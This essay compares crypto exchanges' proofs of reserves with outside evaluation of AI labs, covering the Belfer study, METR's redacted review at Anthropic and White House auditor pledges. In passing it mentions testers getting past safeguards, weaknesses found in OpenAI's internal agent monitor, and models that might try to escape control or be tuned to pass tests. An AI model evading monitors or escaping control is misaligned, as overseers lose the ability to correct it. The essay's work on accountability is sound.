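1. Choose the companies by a rule that ignores their reputations, such as every company that has signed the Seoul commitments, and save the policy each has in force on a chosen day.
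2. Have two people score the wording independently, for example by the share of commitments that an outsider could test. Publish the scores at once.
3. Record a few facts that require no reading of the policy, such as revenue and whether the company lets anyone download its models.
4. Write down the outcomes to measure and the evidence that will count.
5. After a fixed period, perhaps two years, have different people code the outcomes without seeing the scores for wording.

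The test has to measure the same outcomes for every company. If it measured only whether each company kept its own promises, one that promised little could easily score highest. A better outcome would be how often the same outside testers get past each company's safeguards, or whether a company told the authorities about serious incidents on time. Outcomes that depend on what a company publishes should carry little weight. Otherwise the test would repeat the problem with ESG ratings, since a company with a large policy staff could earn high marks for both its wording and its conduct.

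A new test could use some of the evidence in existing scorecards but not their grades, because the graders knew which company they were judging. Assistants could summarize the evidence about each company without naming it or its models. The coders would probably still recognize some companies, so they could guess each company's identity after coding it. The researchers could then report how often the guesses were right, as Efe and colleagues did for their language model.

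A company that rewrites its policy during the two years should stay in the test with its original score, because removing it would hide cases where firm wording did not last. The test also needs a rule for companies that release no major model in the period, since they will have had fewer chances to do anything wrong.

The facts recorded in step 3 serve as the baseline for judging whether wording predicts conduct. Suppose companies with precise policies behave better but are also the richest and can afford larger safety teams. A reader could then rank the companies just as well by revenue as by wording. With so few companies, researchers could not adjust for a dozen characteristics, as Raghunandan and Rajgopal did, so they would have to choose one or two in advance and check whether wording ranks the companies better than these do.

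### How strong a link nine companies would have to show

Suppose that researchers run this test on the nine companies in the AI Safety Index. They rank them from 1 to 9 by wording and again by conduct, then measure how well the two rankings agree with Spearman's rank correlation:

correlation = 1 − 6S / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of companies, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each company's two ranks. For nine companies, the formula becomes 1 − S/120. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If wording and conduct are unrelated, S averages 120 and the correlation averages zero.

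By the usual standard, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. With nine companies, the correlation would have to be at least 0.70, so S could be no more than 36, which leaves little room for exceptions. If the company with the best wording comes fifth in conduct and the company with the fifth-best wording comes first, their two differences of 4, once squared, add 32 to S. Two swaps between neighbors elsewhere in the ranking add another 4, bringing S to the limit of 36.

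Few links between words and deeds are likely to be that strong. If the true correlation were 0.5, which would be useful to a regulator or customer, a test with nine companies would usually miss it:

| Companies | Correlation needed | Chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.70 | 20–25% |
| 20 | 0.45 | 60% |
| 30 | 0.36 | 80% |

The 20 companies that made the Seoul commitments would therefore be a much better sample than the nine in the index, though some have published no framework and would need a score for having none. Splitting the policies into hundreds of separate commitments would not solve the problem, because commitments from one company share the same managers, budget and commercial pressures. Two hundred commitments from nine companies are much closer to nine independent observations than to 200.

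Even a significant result would be imprecise. If nine companies showed a correlation of 0.70, the 95% interval for the true value would run from about 0.04 to 0.93, so the link could be almost nonexistent or very strong. The researchers would also have to choose one measure of wording before they began. If they tried ten unrelated measures, none of which predicted anything, the chance that at least one would appear significant would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

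## Checking from inside: proofs of reserves and outside evaluators

Even with a strong statistical link, a depositor would not know whether a particular exchange has the coins today. That information is in the exchange's private ledger, and much of the evidence about an AI lab's models is similarly on the lab's own computers. Many exchanges now let customers check part of the ledger without seeing all of it, and some AI labs have begun to let outside evaluators work in their offices.

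### Four customers in a Merkle tree

A proof of reserves compares the coins an exchange controls with the coins it owes its customers. The coins it controls are fairly easy to show. The exchange names its wallets and proves that it has their secret keys by signing a message. Anyone can then look up the balances on the blockchain. The amount it owes is harder to show because the exchange cannot publish every customer's balance. Most exchanges use a Merkle tree, which combines all the balances into one short code.

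The code comes from a hash function, which turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same hash, changing one digit gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same hash. Suppose an exchange has four customers. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters; real ones usually have 64.

| Entry | What the exchange hashes | Coins | Hash |
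|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Her secret code and balance | 3 | 9f2c |
| Ben | His secret code and balance | 5 | 41ab |
| Chen | His secret code and balance | 2 | d07e |
| Dora | Her secret code and balance | 10 | 6b35 |
| Left pair | Ana's and Ben's hashes and balances | 8 | e518 |
| Right pair | Chen's and Dora's hashes and balances | 12 | 27f0 |
| Root | Both pairs' hashes and totals | 20 | b3c9 |

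The exchange publishes the root, which commits it to owing 20 coins in total. To let Ben check that his five coins are in that total, it sends him Ana's hash and balance without her name, and the hash and total of the right pair. Ben then does three calculations:

1. He hashes his own code and balance and gets 41ab.
2. He combines this with Ana's entry and gets e518, with a total of 8.
3. He combines that with the right pair and gets b3c9, with a total of 20.

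The result matches the published root, so the exchange counted Ben's balance correctly. If it had recorded him as owning one coin, his first hash and the root would both have been different. The check stays short even at a large exchange, because each extra step doubles the number of customers covered. Ben needed two entries from the exchange, and he would need about 20 if it had a million accounts.

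Ben's check covers only his own account. If the exchange left Dora out and reported a total of 10, only Dora could discover it. Suppose each customer has a 1% chance of checking. If an exchange left out 10 accounts, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one owner would notice, and with 100 accounts the chance would be 63%. A dishonest exchange would be less likely to be caught if it left out accounts that nobody had used for years.

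An exchange could also invent a customer with a balance of −10, which would halve the total without removing anyone. FTX's ledger contained a huge negative balance because Alameda owed the exchange billions of dollars. If FTX had added up all its accounts, Alameda's balance would have canceled out much of what FTX owed customers. Binance and OKX now add a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that every balance in the tree is at least zero without revealing any of them.

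### Enough coins on the day

Suppose the exchange's wallets hold exactly 20 coins. Its reserve ratio is 20 / 20, or 100%, and all four customers can confirm that it counted their balances. The exchange can still be insolvent if it owes money to someone who is not in the tree. If it borrowed six coins from a lender last year and spent them, it owes 26 coins and has 20. If it failed and paid all creditors the same fraction of what it owed them, customers would get back about 77% of their coins.

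It can also borrow the coins just for the check. Here the exchange lost six coins long ago, and publishes its proof on June 30:

| | June 29 | June 30 | July 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins in its wallets | 14 | 20 | 14 |
| Owed to customers | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Owed to the lender | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Reserve ratio | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| True shortfall | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If Dora and Ana withdraw their 13 coins on July 2, one coin is left for Ben and Chen, who own seven. An outsider might spot this trick because the wallets are public. A checker should look at the wallets' balances for several days before and after the proof. If large amounts arrive just before it and leave just after, the checker has reason to ask who owned them. Borrowing would be harder still if the exchange did not choose the dates of its proofs.

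Bybit's case shows that borrowed reserves matter in practice even when an exchange hides nothing. After the $1.5 billion theft of February 2025, Bybit refilled its reserves within days, partly with loans, and a new proof showed that it had enough coins to cover all its customers' balances. Bybit disclosed the loans, but someone who saw only the proof could not have told how much it owed to lenders. The proofs Bybit had published before the theft gave no warning of it, because a proof of reserves does not test how well an exchange protects its keys.

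### Which exchanges publish proofs, and what accountants attest

Kraken published one of the first proofs of reserves in 2014, but most large exchanges adopted them only after FTX collapsed. Going into 2026, Binance, OKX, Bybit, Bitget, KuCoin and Kraken were publishing proofs that customers could check, most of them about once a month. Coinbase relies instead on the audited accounts it has to publish as a listed company.

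Binance, OKX and KuCoin all published proofs of reserves while they were breaking American laws they later pleaded guilty to violating. Their proofs may well have been accurate, but a proof of reserves is not a sign of good conduct in general.

Accountants attest to much less than the word "proof" suggests. They often work under agreed-upon procedures, in which the client lists the steps and the accountant carries them out and reports the results, without giving an opinion on whether the client is sound. Mazars did this for Binance's bitcoin in late 2022, then stopped such work for all its crypto clients within weeks. In March 2023 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises American auditors, warned investors that proof-of-reserves reports are not audits and do not cover an exchange's other debts or show whether it borrowed the coins.

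A full audit does cover debts, but it comes out only once a year. It also has to include every company that handles the money, and FTX's audits did not.

### What companies do after an adverse finding

An AI lab has no equivalent of a wallet balance that strangers can look up. Outsiders learn about its models mostly by testing them, and government institutes, universities and nonprofits have published hundreds of such tests. In November 2026 Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler examined what companies did with the results, in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*

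They collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and narrowed down the findings in stages:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results about a named model or developer that may point to a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Those that met criteria for significant risk, set in advance | 179 |
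| Those with no specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86%) |

A company's action counted as a response only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and attribute it explicitly to the finding. Only 25 findings, or 14%, had a response that met these criteria.

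Companies may act without saying so. A lab that describes how it closed a gap may help attackers find the next one, and a lab whose engineers had already noticed a problem has no reason to credit an outsider for it. The Belfer Center study counts both cases as no response. If companies quietly fixed half of the 154 problems with no recorded response, they would have dealt with 102 of all 179, or 57%. Companies also had less than four months to respond to findings from August 2026 before the study appeared on November 18. The 86% figure therefore cannot be read as the share of warnings that companies ignored, and the study claims only limited public evidence of consistent responses.

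The strict definition is still useful to customers, because someone deciding whether to rely on a model cannot tell a problem the lab fixed silently from one it left alone. An evaluator who receives no reply also does not know whether to test again. Government action did not make up for the missing replies. The study found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings influenced policy, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

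A company's public response does not prove that it fixed the problem, either. In a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. OpenAI said it had patched the ones that affected systems in use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had not verified the patches.

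### METR's staff at Anthropic

Most of the evaluators in the Belfer study worked from outside. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a team from METR "employee-like access", which it describes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It reasoned that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the information and report their conclusions.

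Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with internal tools similar to those that Anthropic's own risk assessment teams use, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove material in predefined categories of sensitive information. Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of those categories, so the categories limit what it can remove only to the extent that it interprets them narrowly.

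The terms were looser still for METR's main report, which appeared three weeks later. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The work began in August, so it may have been done under older terms than the ones Anthropic announced. METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. That right matters because without it readers could not tell a complete report from a redacted one.

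AI now does some of Anthropic's research, and the report estimates how much faster that research has become. Bot Mutiny describes eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, who interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

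### What access added

METR was able to compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

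The public sentence was not false, and its wording is supported by Anthropic's view that its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the sentence left out how close the estimate was, and no scorecard or archive search would have revealed that.

METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in print. In May it reviewed the February Risk Report's section on automated research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk (METR, 2026). In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If an evaluator always endorsed its host, its endorsement would be uninformative, like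 a claim that every exchange makes. These reviews are some evidence that METR's approval depends on what it finds.

### Where access failed

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a real concern in a report on how a leading lab speeds up its research, because the best evidence consists largely of methods that rivals would like to copy. But the redactions leave the public with little means of checking METR's judgment. Redactions mattered much less in a pilot earlier in the year that covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, no company redacted anything important to METR's conclusions.

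British members of parliament tried to see the missing evidence. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on December 4 to give a House of Commons committee the unredacted report, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that a reason not to publish something is not a reason to refuse to share it with a committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11. Byrne's argument is sound, although a committee without technical staff might learn less from the evidence than METR did. Anthropic's answer will show whether it objected to publication or to any further scrutiny.

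Anthropic also dropped part of METR's review midway, before METR had reached a conclusion on it, according to Bot Mutiny. METR had planned to check how the company divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Outsiders could never settle this kind of claim about OpenAI's 20% pledge.

Companies can also decline a test. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute in September. The same month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. By October both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people quoted in Reuters'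 *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The talks were continuing, so this does not show that either company broke its word. The redactions to METR's report do show that Anthropic uses "key findings" to mean the conclusions and not the evidence behind them.

### The promise to hire auditors by December 31

In September 2026 six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an AI safety accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the White House published on December 3. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

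None of these commitments is due yet, so this is the right time to write down what would count as breaking them:

| Commitment | Deadline | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | December 31, 2026 | No such team on that date |
| Hire an external auditor | December 31, 2026 | No signed agreement with an outside auditor |
| Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | December 31, 2026 | No published roadmap with a timeline |
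| Have minimum internal standards for the controls | January 31, 2027 | No standards in force, which outsiders may be unable to see |
| "Aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee | January 31, 2027 | Almost nothing, because a company can aim and miss |

With six companies, that makes 30 entries. The roadmap is the easiest to judge because a company must publish it to keep the promise. Most of these companies already have safety teams, so a checker should also note whether the "new" team existed before the accord.

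The meaning of "hire" must be settled before the deadline. Anthropic describes the September accord as a pledge to partner with independent "auditors or evaluators", and by October it was working with METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. METR does not accept money from AI companies, so a literal reader could say that Anthropic has not hired it. Accenture would count as hired, but *The awkward honesty of Anthropic paying its own evaluator*, by the anonymous commentator claudenews (2026), describes it as a paid evaluator that is also Anthropic's customer and business partner. The most sensible rule is to accept any outside organization with a signed agreement to examine the company's safety practices, and to record separately who pays it.

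A company could meet the deadline with a contract that covers very little. Financial auditors work to detailed accounting standards, but AI safety has no equivalent. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature because labs do not make standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. There is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, and labs may have trained their models to do well on the existing tests. An auditor can still establish simpler facts, such as whether a lab ran the tests its own policy requires.

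### Five points of comparison

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal from January 2026 by researchers at many institutions, observes that outsiders examine AI less rigorously than they do consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). How much an inspection is worth depends largely on its terms, and those of the three arrangements described here differ widely:

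| | Proof of reserves | METR at Anthropic | Auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The exchange | METR's donors, while Anthropic supplies free computing, equipment and workspace | Presumably the lab |
| Who chooses the scope | The exchange | METR and Anthropic, but Anthropic dropped one planned check | The commitment leaves it open |
| What the checker can see | The customer's own entry, the total owed and the wallets | Internal tools, data and staff | The commitment leaves it open |
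| Who may publish | The exchange, and any customer who finds a mismatch | METR, after Anthropic's redactions | The commitment leaves it open |
| What follows an adverse finding | Customers can withdraw their coins | METR can publish but cannot order a fix | The commitment leaves it open |

Evaluators' need for access may put more pressure on them than payment, which attracts the most suspicion. METR takes no fee from Anthropic but depends on it for access, and it acknowledges that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. A member of its team also declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports, by contrast, left out the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access. A report that omits these facts deserves less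 weight, even if its tests were excellent.

Control of the scope probably matters more than payment. Even an honest examiner who works for free can mislead readers if the company decides which questions to leave out, because readers are unlikely to notice that a check they never heard about is missing. Readers of an evaluator's report should therefore look for a list of what the evaluator asked to see but was not shown.

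All three designs are weakest after an adverse finding. Binance's monitors, by contrast, work under settlements that allow FinCEN to demand a suspended $150 million penalty. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology argued that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, including a duty for companies to fix what the testers find. OpenAI is backing the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require labs to embed outside evaluators. Such a requirement would end a company's power to refuse evaluators, but would not by itself make the company act on their findings.

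A lab could improve on this without waiting for a law. It could promise to answer every significant finding in public within, say, 60 days. Each answer would name the evaluator and state whether the lab has fixed the problem, disputes it or accepts the risk. The lab could describe a fix in general terms if the details would help attackers, and let the evaluator test the model again. This would cost little compared with retraining a model, and it would replace a vague assurance about welcoming scrutiny with dated commitments.
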